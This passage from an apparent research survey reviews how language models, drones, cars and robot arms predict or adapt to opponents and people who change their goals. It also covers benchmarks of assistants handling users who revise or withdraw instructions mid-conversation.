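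GPT-5.4 was much worse at inferring the belief from the history. In 24 other recorded matches, the beliefs it reported were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent, and asking it for a belief as well as a forecast didn't reliably improve the forecast. Given the same observations, its forecasts were typically off by 24 percentage points, compared with 14 for a predictor trained on similar games. The histories therefore contained evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't use, although the other predictor could also draw on its training.

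Training a model to forecast didn't remove this difficulty. After Xie, Zhao and Wilson trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the opponents' action probabilities, its typical error was 11 percentage points when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, and 23 when it didn't. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the mean squared error by about a third when the prompt gave only the history, but the forecasts got worse for the simplest belief-based opponent.

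### Language models compared with people

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in two games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The players took the employee's role for all 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often they worked and considered how its own choices would shape their expectations.

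DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 played this game badly by default because they hardly ever varied their choice, working in only 1 percent and 5 percent of rounds, respectively. The researchers then told these models and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three earned more, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human average. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse.

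This agrees with the hide-and-seek results, where a model's play improved although its forecasts stayed poor. In the inspection game, groups of players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more. The instruction to predict may therefore have helped DeepSeek and Gemini mainly by breaking a fixed habit. GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, scored 26.6 without the instruction, not significantly different from the human score.

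The second game was rock-paper-scissors, played in blocks of 40 rounds against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and its advantage grew with the opponent's sophistication. People did slightly worse against more sophisticated opponents, and DeepSeek did much worse.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted a cognitive model to the players' choices to estimate what each player believed about the opponent's depth of reasoning. Among the players it classed as the deepest reasoners, both GPT-5 and people ended each block with beliefs that were more accurate than chance, and GPT-5's were more accurate than people's. But these beliefs are estimates inferred from the players' choices, and how often a player seemed to adapt correctly was not statistically significantly related to its score.

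The conditions favored GPT-5 in some ways. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and had three seconds to choose. People also played all three opponents in turn, so they may have carried over assumptions from the previous one. Each run of GPT-5 faced a single opponent, and the researchers later joined the runs for analysis. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 could adapt to an opponent when it started fresh, but not that it could revise an assumption that no longer held.

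### Simulating the opponent in a negotiation

Negotiation adds free-form messages and private information. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle repeatedly over an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth up to 63 to the buyer. Neither side knew the other's limit. In one test, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times. The test covered every pairing of seven styles, such as "cunning" and "fairness valuing". Although both copies could see the record of earlier rounds, their average rewards in the last five negotiations were mostly about the same as in the first five.

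Liu and colleagues then added an explicit opponent model based on fictitious play:

1. A second language model reads the past negotiations, summarizes how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent proposes five different strategies and writes a possible next message for each.
3. For each message, the agent and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

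They tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in the haggling game and a game where two players exchange resources. It produced the largest improvement over the plain model in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of its leads over the next-best method were tiny. Letting the model think longer without a separate opponent model helped less, and sometimes made the results worse. The simulations also became more accurate as the history grew, which suggests the opponent model was learning something useful.

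Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by relying on a wrong opponent model. If the model's probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_h$ at each of the opponent's turns, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent that plays best against the model loses at most the sum of those errors. In a ten-turn negotiation with an error of 0.05 at each of the opponent's five turns, the loss is at most 0.25. The bound assumes the agent finds the best strategy against its opponent model, while the method in the experiments chose among five candidates.

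The opponent model is meant to imitate the opponent's average behavior over all past negotiations, as though the opponent never changed. Liu and colleagues point out that fictitious play with some added randomness has low regret even against an opponent that changes. But their guarantee is only relative to the best single strategy for the whole game. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads for 100 rounds and then tails for 100. Any single strategy averages zero over the 200 rounds, so an agent can earn nothing and still have no regret. An agent that noticed the switch after three rounds would earn 194.

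### What the language-model studies and small games leave open

Making a model predict its opponent before acting raised payoffs in the inspection game and in the negotiations, but had mixed results in hide-and-seek. Against ToM2, asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction and a best response raised its average by 9 points per match as hider and made no clear difference as seeker. Against an opponent that repeated successful choices and changed unsuccessful ones, the same format lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's average by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. Those Qwen runs also differed in their prompts and software, so the format may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that acts consistently on a wrong prediction can do worse than one that doesn't predict.

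GPT-5 adapted to each opponent's depth of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5.4 couldn't accurately report its opponent's beliefs in hide-and-seek. These findings about how well strong models understand their opponents may be compatible. Choosing a good reply to one of three kinds of opponent may not require the exact probability that GPT-5.4 had to report, and a player can act on a belief that it reports badly.

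None of the three studies tested a language model against an opponent programmed to switch strategies abruptly. The opponents adapted from round to round, but in hide-and-seek and rock-paper-scissors each followed a single set of rules throughout a match. The studies therefore report no detection delays or false-alarm rates for language models to compare with those of the older algorithms.

Winning at hide-and-seek also can't show that a model's probabilities are accurate enough for the planner's decision at the junction. With only two actions, a seeker that gives action 1 a probability of 51 percent makes the same choice as one that gives it 99 percent. At the junction, the choice between braking and holding speed depended on whether the planner gave "yield" a probability above or below 99 percent.

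Agents in these games also had far more time to learn than they would in most encounters. The soccer opponent that switched at random kept each strategy for 200 games, while a driver at a junction may change their mind once and drive away a few seconds later.

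## Experiments with robots and people who change their goals

A robot near a person may have only a few seconds to detect that its prediction of the person's movement is wrong, and the person may change course for a reason the robot can't detect. The robot can rely less on its prediction and keep its distance, or it can try to infer the person's new goal. Researchers have mostly tested these two responses separately.

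### Trusting the prediction less

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The drone assumes the person is heading for a known goal $g$ and predicts each step $a$ with the inverse-planning formula, in which the probability of a step is proportional to $e^{-\beta Q_g(a)}$. $Q_g(a)$ is the total distance the person will walk to the goal if they take step $a$ first. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance and interpret it as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as an unknown that measures how well the drone's model fits the person. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the detour looks irrational if the drone's model doesn't include the spill.

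The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten possible values of $\beta$. After every observed step, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favors the values under which that step was more likely.

Suppose the goal is far away, and the person can walk a meter forward, stand still, or step a meter to either side or back. A sidestep adds 1 meter to the total distance and a step back adds 2. Standing still adds nothing, because the formula counts distance and not time. A high and a low value of $\beta$ then give very different predictions:

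| Next step | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 50% | 20.8% |
| Stand still | 50% | 20.8% |
| Left (or right) | 0.002% | 19.8% |
| Back | almost 0 | 18.8% |

If the drone starts by assigning these two values equal probability, four steps forward raise the probability of the high value to 0.97. A single sidestep then cuts it to 0.004, and the person has to take seven more steps forward before it passes 0.5 again. Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities drift back toward equal between observations, so that older observations count for less. With a drift of 2 percent per step, as in the junction calculation, the probability passes 0.5 again after four steps.

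To predict where the person will be, the drone applies the formula repeatedly, weighting each value of $\beta$ by its belief in that value. It rejects any path on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent at any moment. In the example, the drone initially gives a 10 percent chance that the person's next step will be to the left. After four steps forward, the chance is 0.6 percent, so the drone may fly through that spot. After the sidestep, it is about 20 percent, and the drone has to keep farther away.

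The 1 percent limit applies to each moment separately. A path with a 0.9 percent risk at each of ten moments would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan constantly as it sees more.

Researchers recorded 16 people walking 48 paths in total, then replayed each recording while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive drone with two others that kept $\beta$ fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always stayed at a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person. It also reached its destination sooner than either.

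In a third setup, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which wasn't on the drones' list of goals. The three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person. All the measured comparisons were open-loop tests, which used recorded walkers who couldn't react to the drone.

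### Updating a car's safety region

Recalculating everywhere another car could go each time $\beta$ changes is usually too slow. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do most of the computation in advance. Their planner uses Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts another driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves. The planner divides the variance of each curve by $\beta$, which ranges from 1 (full confidence) down to 0.03, where the curves are almost six times as wide. A second network, trained beforehand, then gives the region the other car could reach within three seconds. Checking for a collision takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

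The planner was tested in simulation on two scenes where Trajectron++ predicts badly. In one, a car waiting in the right-hand lane starts a U-turn as the self-driving car approaches at 21 meters per second. Trajectron++ initially predicts that the waiting car will stay put or move slowly. With the confidence estimate, the self-driving car detects the danger 52 meters before its stop line and stops there with moderate braking. Without the estimate, it detects the danger at 10 meters and crashes, because it needs 22 meters to stop even at maximum braking. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign while the surrounding cars stay put. The confidence estimate gives the self-driving car 48 meters of warning instead of 6.

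As the U-turn continues, Trajectron++ predicts it better and the planner's confidence in those predictions recovers. The planner therefore widens its safety region only while the predictions are bad, whereas a fixed worst-case margin would always be wide.

However, the safety assurance covers only some of what a driver might do. At each moment, the planner covers only the central 7.5 percent of the curve for steering and for acceleration. Even at the lowest confidence, the widened range includes only about 41 percent of the original curve. The region is still fairly large because the planner allows for a driver who holds the most extreme covered values for the full three seconds, but the assurance doesn't cover a driver who swerves harder than that. Nakamura and Bansal also set the lower limit of 0.03 by hand to work well in these two scenes, which aren't enough to establish how often the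 car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

### Corrections that fit no known objective

A drone or a car only has to stay out of people's way, but a household robot also has to learn what they want. Bobu and colleagues applied the confidence estimate to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. When someone pushes the arm, the robot computes how the push would change the features it knows about, such as the cup's height above the table. It then finds the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on those features, and estimates

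$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest equivalent, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose a push of strength 3 would have been enough to lower the cup. If the person pushed with strength 3.2, almost straight down, the estimate is about 13 times as high as if they pushed with strength 5, mostly sideways. A large wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

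To learn what counts as a low estimate, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each make corrections for a stated purpose, so they knew which ones the robot's features could explain. The robot can then convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability $w$ that a new push is about something it knows. It changes the weights $\hat\theta$ that it gives to its features by

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-\alpha\,w\,(\Phi_{\text{push}}-\Phi_{\text{plan}})$$

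where $\Phi$ stands for the values of the features with and without the push, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. A robot without the confidence estimate in effect sets $w$ to 1 and learns from every push in full.

Twelve participants then corrected the robot in four tasks, two in which the cup was too high and two in which it was tilted. In one task of each pair, the robot's list of features left out the one that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than one that learned from every push. When the list included that feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence estimate, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better.

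A robot that discounts a person's push to correct the cup's angle still doesn't learn to keep the cup level, so the person may have to correct it again next time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask what they meant.

A robot can also be confident in a wrong explanation of what a person wants. In a separate study, 12 people guided the arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that goal. When the demonstrations began from one position, the robot correctly had little confidence in any explanation. When they began from another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. More varied demonstrations make this mistake less likely, but a person who nudges a robot once may not provide that variety.

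### Finding the new goal

Each participant in these correction studies had a fixed objective, and Bobu and colleagues left the study of people who change their minds to future work. One way to track a person's changing goals is to learn only from recent behavior. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* describes a method that re-estimates a person's preferences from short windows of observations, which also helps it identify when the person's intent changes.

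A robot can also allow for the possibility that a person has changed goals. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, designed a system that helps a user steer a robot arm toward one of several objects with a joystick. It uses the same kind of calculation as the version of the junction planner that allows for switches, but assumes a 10 percent chance at each step that the user has changed goals. The arm doesn't help unless the most likely object's probability is more than 30 percentage points above the next, since helping toward the wrong object can be worse than not helping. When the user changes goals, the old object's lead has to shrink before the new one can overtake it, so the help will usually fade out before it resumes in the new direction.

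This is harder in tasks where different goals share many steps. If a cook has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew, the chopping is still useful. If the cook decides to make a smoothie, it isn't. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a robot that tries to work out which past actions still count. The robot has a list of recipes and a bank of action sequences that could produce each one. It takes turns with the person and works as follows:

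1. Track candidate histories. The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which makes sense for some recipe. It adds every new action to all of them.
2. Test for a change. If at least one subset still fits a recipe in the bank, the robot assumes that the goal hasn't changed. If none does, it declares a change.
3. Choose which past actions still count. The robot ranks the person's actions by how many sequences in the bank include them. It drops the most specialized ones first, until the rest fit a single recipe together with the newest action. It continues until it has up to three such subsets.
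4. Choose a helpful action that will make the person's next one informative. The robot scores each possible action by how many of the remaining recipes it would help, and plans up to three actions ahead.

Suppose the person fetches berries, switches on the blender, and then pours yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. No recipe uses all three actions, so the robot concludes that the goal has changed. More recipes use berries than use the blender, so it discards the blender action first. Berries and yogurt in a glass fit a fruit parfait, which becomes a candidate for the new goal.

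In the fourth step, the robot probes the person's goal while also helping them. If the person might be making a smoothie or a parfait, the robot can fetch the yogurt, which both recipes need. Because actions can't be repeated, the person has fewer shared steps left and is more likely to choose a step that belongs to only one recipe. The robot takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action.

The test in the second step can't detect a switch until the person does something that doesn't fit the old recipe. If someone chopping vegetables for a salad decides to make stew instead, this delay may do little harm, since the vegetables can be used in either dish. But the robot may meanwhile fetch something needed only for the salad.

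### The cooking experiment

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. A person's goal could change from any recipe to any of the other 29, which gave 870 pairs, and they ran each pair three times. They simulated three kinds of people: one who never changed goals, one who switched once without making mistakes, and one who switched once and had a 10 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. With no mistakes, a task took an average of 28.7 steps, shared between the person and the robot.

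They compared their method with three others. One was Jain and Argall's filter, adapted to cooking, which allows for changes of goal but only observes the person. The other two choose actions that reveal the person's goal but assume it stays fixed. One of these, critical decision points, steers the person toward informative choices, and the other maximizes the information the robot expects to gain.

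When the person switched recipes, the robot identified the new one sooner with Ghose and colleagues' method than with the others, and it also stopped making wrong guesses sooner. The second result is stronger evidence, because a robot can name the right recipe by luck. A robot guessing at random among 30 recipes has a 29 percent chance of naming the right one at least once in ten guesses. When the person kept one goal, the robot made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task with both this method and Jain and Argall's filter.

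A robot whose every action was wrong could double the length of the task, to about 57 steps. The new method added few steps with any of the three simulated people. Only the new method both allowed for switches and chose revealing actions, so the experiment can't show how much each feature contributed to the improvement.

Ghose and colleagues also tested their method on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher did one run with their method and one with Jain and Argall's filter, each time starting a berry smoothie and switching to a fruit parfait at the same point. With Ghose and colleagues' method, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass for the smoothie, quickly detected the switch when the researcher poured the yogurt into the glass, and then fetched oatmeal. Jain and Argall's filter identified the smoothie correctly but had trouble recognizing the parfait until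 the last step. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right recipe was among the robot's top three.

### Working without a fixed list of goals

The cooking robot can only identify goals on its list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a method without that restriction. The person starts with a loose request, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner." A language model then proposes dishes that fit the request and the actions so far, scores them, and adds or removes dishes as the person continues.

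The robot can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy $H$ of its belief, which is zero when it is sure of one goal and $\log n$ when $n$ goals are equally likely. It asks when

$$H>C(t)\,\log n$$

where $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily until it reaches a minimum. For example, if the robot gives one dish a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, its entropy is 68 percent of the maximum. It would ask if the cost were 0.5, but stay quiet if it had just asked and the cost were 0.9. It then chooses the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether the person wants red or white sauce.

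In simulated cooking tasks, BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only language or only actions, and its predictions were more stable. Like the earlier robot, it takes turns with the person. Its entropy depends only on the dishes that the language model has proposed, so if the model strongly favors a wrong dish and leaves out the right one, the entropy is low and the robot doesn't ask. This is the same missing-hypothesis problem, although the language model can still propose the right dish after each new action.

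### People who pause, make mistakes or want something unlisted

A person who stops walking may be reconsidering where to go. In the drone's formula, standing still is as efficient as walking straight ahead, so a pause raises the drone's confidence in the old goal as much as a step forward does. If the formula also counted time, a long pause could lower that confidence. Jain and Argall's system has a related problem. It uses the arm's distance from each object as evidence, so an arm that hovers while the user thinks keeps adding evidence for whichever object is closest. The cooking robot doesn't have this problem, but only because neither side is allowed to wait.

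A person's mistakes affect the methods differently. A stumble to the side makes the drone give the person more room for a few steps, which hardly hinders the drone. The corrected arm discounts an accidental push if the push doesn't fit the arm's known features. In the kitchen, a mistake can make the robot declare that the person's goal has changed. The robot then keeps the mistaken action in every new candidate history, because it assumes that the newest action belongs to the new goal. It may help with the wrong recipe until another action contradicts that goal. In a task of average length, a person who errs 10 percent of the time has about a three in four chance of making at least one mistake. The method still did better than the others with such a person, but Ghose and colleagues' measures include the effects of false alarms without counting the alarms separately.

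Lowering confidence works best when the person's goal isn't on the robot's list and the robot only has to avoid the person. The drone can keep clear of someone walking back across the room without knowing why they are doing it. The robot arm avoids learning the wrong lesson from a person's correction, but still can't do what the person wants. The cooking robot does worst when the goal is unlisted, because it treats an action that fits no candidate as a switch to another recipe on its list. If the person is making something else, the robot may settle on whichever listed recipe shares the most ingredients with it.

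A robot can combine the two responses by keeping a joint belief over $\beta$ and the goal, as Fisac and colleagues describe. It then becomes cautious first and regains confidence once a new goal explains the person's movements. This requires giving older evidence less weight over time. In the walking example, if the person took four steps toward one listed goal and then turned at a right angle toward another, they would otherwise have to take more than 40 steps before the drone accepted the new goal, because the first four steps had made that goal seem almost impossible. Fisac and colleagues also suggest re-estimating the goal when confidence falls. A kitchen robot could do the same, and hold back from helping when no recipe explains the person's actions well.

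These experiments do not show how well either response works when people change their minds on their own. The walkers followed assigned routes, the participants who corrected the arm were told what to correct, and in the kitchen, software or a researcher following a plan made the switches. An undecided person may hesitate, start on both goals, or go back to the first one, but Ghose and colleagues' simulated cooks switched only once and then kept to the new recipe.

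## Experiments with language-model assistants whose users change their minds

A user can tell a language-model assistant about a change of goal directly, for example by saying "Actually, make it Brooklyn," whereas a robot has to infer the change from a person's movements. The assistant still has to work out which earlier instructions the change affects. Before each reply, the model processes a conversation that contains the old instruction, its own answers to it and the correction. The old instruction is a superseded intent, meaning one the user has replaced or withdrawn, and an assistant that still follows it is acting on a stale assumption.

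Researchers can study this using ordinary test questions with known answers. They spread a question over several messages, sometimes having the user change their mind partway through, and compare the model's final answer with the one it gives when it receives the final version of the question in a single message.

### Guessing before the user has finished

Assistants can also do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit, even if the user never changes their mind. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one math problem, the simulated user asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. Across six kinds of task, from writing code to summarizing documents, scores were on average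 39 percent lower than when the user gave the complete request at once. GPT-4.1's score for writing database queries fell from 93 percent to 46 percent.

When the models received the same fragments as a list in one message, they kept 95 percent of their original score, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. The grading favored the longer conversations, because it counted a model's best attempt. A model's good runs were only about 16 percent worse than with complete requests, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points.

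Laban and colleagues trace much of this to early guesses. The models often gave a full answer before they had all the requirements, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer as the user added details.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that a provisional answer to an incomplete request is reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive replies. They think the failure comes afterward, when the model misreads the user. For example, when the user supplies the next part of the request, the model may take it as acceptance of its last answer.

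To test this, they added a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request. The assistant then answers only that request. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 percent when the user gave a complete request, 48.5 percent when the user spread it over several messages, and 72.6 percent when the mediator rewrote those messages. A memory tool that helped the assistant remember more facts was much less effective, raising the older GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 56.5 percent, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

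Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That may be true early in a conversation, but these simulated users have supplied every requirement by the last message. Models also did nearly as well as usual when they got the same fragments all at once, so they had the information they needed but used it badly. It also helped the mediator that it learned its rewriting rules from a few failed conversations with the same kind of simulated user. One rule is that a user who hasn't approved the last answer is dissatisfied with it, which may not be true of real people.

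### Building changes of mind into a test

In July 2026, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, described a way to add real changes of mind without writing new answers. It works backward from the original question:

1. Extract. A language model splits the question into a task, such as finding a restaurant, and its details, such as the city and the cuisine.
2. Invent a past. For a revision, the model makes up an earlier value that the user will correct, such as New York before Brooklyn. For a task switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some details with the real one.
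3. Schedule. A program puts the events in order, so that each wrong value comes before its correction and the user fully specifies a task before leaving it.
4. Write. Each message contains only what is new, as it usually would in conversation.
5. Grade. By the last message, the user wants exactly what the original question asked for, so the original grader can score the answer.

The main experiment put two reveals, two revisions and two task switches into conversations of up to seven user messages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the complete question and then for the conversation with changes.

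| Model | Math | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
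| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The math problems are at grade-school level, and all nine models answered at least 95 percent of them correctly when given the whole question. Their accuracy then fell by between 16 and 22 percentage points.

The software results are harder to interpret. Several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching files, and three of the nine made no correct repairs. DeepSeek V3.2, whose score did not drop, had a limit of 200 because it tended to run out. There were also only 50 software tasks, so Gemini's loss of two points amounts to a single task.

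Plain corrections caused few errors. GPT 5.5 scored 97.0 percent on math after two revisions and 96.0 percent after two reveals, but 87.5 percent after two task switches. Its database scores followed the same pattern. In web research, however, reveals did the most damage, cutting its score from 65 percent to 46 percent.

After a task switch, the assistant has to keep some details and drop others, much as Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot had to decide which past steps were still relevant when the cook changed recipes. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 96 percent of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82 percent of the time in those with two switches. Models also did worse when the user revealed or revised something after a switch than when the switch came last.

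The length of the conversation doesn't explain these losses. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 percent on math conversations with four user messages and 87.5 percent when repeated messages brought the total to seven. With seven messages and more changes, it scored 82.0 percent. More reasoning before each answer made little difference.

Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on such conversations raised the small model Qwen3-4B's score from 64 to 76 percent, and its score on complete questions also rose slightly. But the same procedure produced the training and test conversations, so the model may have learned the habits of these scripted users.

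### Planting instructions that the user later withdraws

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model followed an old instruction or made some other mistake. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, address this with IntentFlux, a test that plants two kinds of outdated information. A variant is a value the user later replaces, such as the choice of programming language. A decoy is a requirement the user later withdraws, as when a user asks for a list in alphabetical order and then says the order doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

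The easy, medium and hard versions allow up to one, three and five variants for each requirement, respectively, and the same numbers of decoys. The conversations usually contained fewer, because not every planned change fitted. At the end, the user asks for the final answer without repeating what it should include.

Eight models each attempted 125 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed perfectly. The gap is the score on complete requests minus the score on hard conversations.

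| Model | Complete request | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 | 0.344 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
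| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.360 |

The scores for complete requests look low because 42 of the tasks ask for captions or summaries, which rarely earn full marks. On the other 83 tasks, the number of perfect answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 79 to 33.

Hard conversations also average 37 turns, compared with 13 for easy ones, in a larger set of 627 tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a control of matching length, in which the user gives all the final requirements in the first message and then only confirms that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5-122B's average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 on the complete request alone, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in the conversations with changes.

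Length alone therefore did little harm overall, but math was an exception. The model's math score fell from 0.952 on the complete request to 0.667 in both kinds of conversation, apparently because it committed to an answer too soon.

The control removes the changes of mind, but it also removes the gradual disclosure that caused so much trouble in Laban and colleagues' experiments. Part of the difference between 0.734 and 0.469 may come from the assistant receiving the requirements one at a time. A test in which users revealed requirements gradually but never withdrew any would help separate the two effects.

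Zhang and colleagues read the conversations and found that models often left out what the user had withdrawn. In tasks that required function calls, a common error was to put a new value in the wrong place. A user might change the departure city, for instance, and the assistant would change the destination. The gap therefore measures how much harder it is to work out the final request from the conversation, and only some of that difficulty comes from obeying old instructions.

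### Keeping a list of what the user still wants

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, StateForge, keeps the current requirements in an explicit list. After each user message, a tracker model adds, replaces or deletes entries. The system then places the list just before the newest message. Separate components track the required output format and check the answer against it.

They tested StateForge on the medium version with Qwen3.5-122B. Its scores differ somewhat between experiments, so they are comparable only within each one.

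| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation condensed by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Conversation condensed by another method | 0.392 |
| Conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation and the true list | 0.549 |
| Complete request, with no earlier conversation | 0.778 |

Summaries helped little or not at all, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one without making clear which one applies.

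An assistant can also keep relying on conclusions it drew from an instruction that the user has since changed. Suppose a user is planning a dinner for ten guests at $30 each, and the assistant notes a total budget of $300. The user then says only six people are coming. If the assistant updates the guest count but keeps the $300 budget, nothing looks contradictory, because the budget now allows $50 per guest. But the user still wants to spend $30 per guest, so the assistant may book a restaurant that is too expensive.

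But the assistant shouldn't discard everything it concluded before the change. If it chose a neighborhood because the user works there, that choice suits six guests as well as ten. StateForge therefore lists what the user said separately from what the assistant concluded, and removes a conclusion when the instruction it was based on changes.

The experiments don't show that the improvement came from this structure. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428, while a plain recap that used as much computation scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit may come from reminding the model of the current request in almost any form. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, but trackers with 2 or 4 billion did significantly worse.

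Even the true list closed only 44 percent of the gap between the bare conversation and the complete request. The model could still see the whole conversation, and the earlier text seems to have interfered even when the model had a correct account of what the user wanted. Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT 5.5. After two task switches, it answered 65 percent of database questions correctly. It answered 75 percent correctly when every message restated the current request, and 80 percent when it was given the complete question.

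In one experiment, an assistant scored lower when the user changed the request along the way, but not when the user also restated it at the end. The assistant, Qwen3.5-122B, used live tools to handle deliveries, shop services and travel bookings. Its average score was 0.697 when the user made the final request at the start, 0.594 when the request changed, and 0.720 when the user changed and then restated it. The model fully completed 19 percent of the tasks in all three conditions, so only the partial credit differed.

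Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to write up everything the user has requested, then starting a new conversation with that text. This removes the old instructions and the assistant's early guesses, but it also removes any files the assistant has read and any unfinished work. The method also depends on the new request being correct. Liu and colleagues' mediator hides the old conversation from the assistant in the same way, and GPT-5.2 still scored 18 points lower with the mediator than with a complete request.

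### How quickly an assistant follows a change

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly an assistant adapts when a customer changes goals, using simulated customer service for banking, airlines and retail. A final score can't distinguish an assistant that adapts at once from one that continues the old task for ten turns and then catches up. In one task, a customer asks the assistant to unlock a card, then wants to dispute a charge. The test counts the turns from the customer's change until the assistant acknowledges it, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the new goal.

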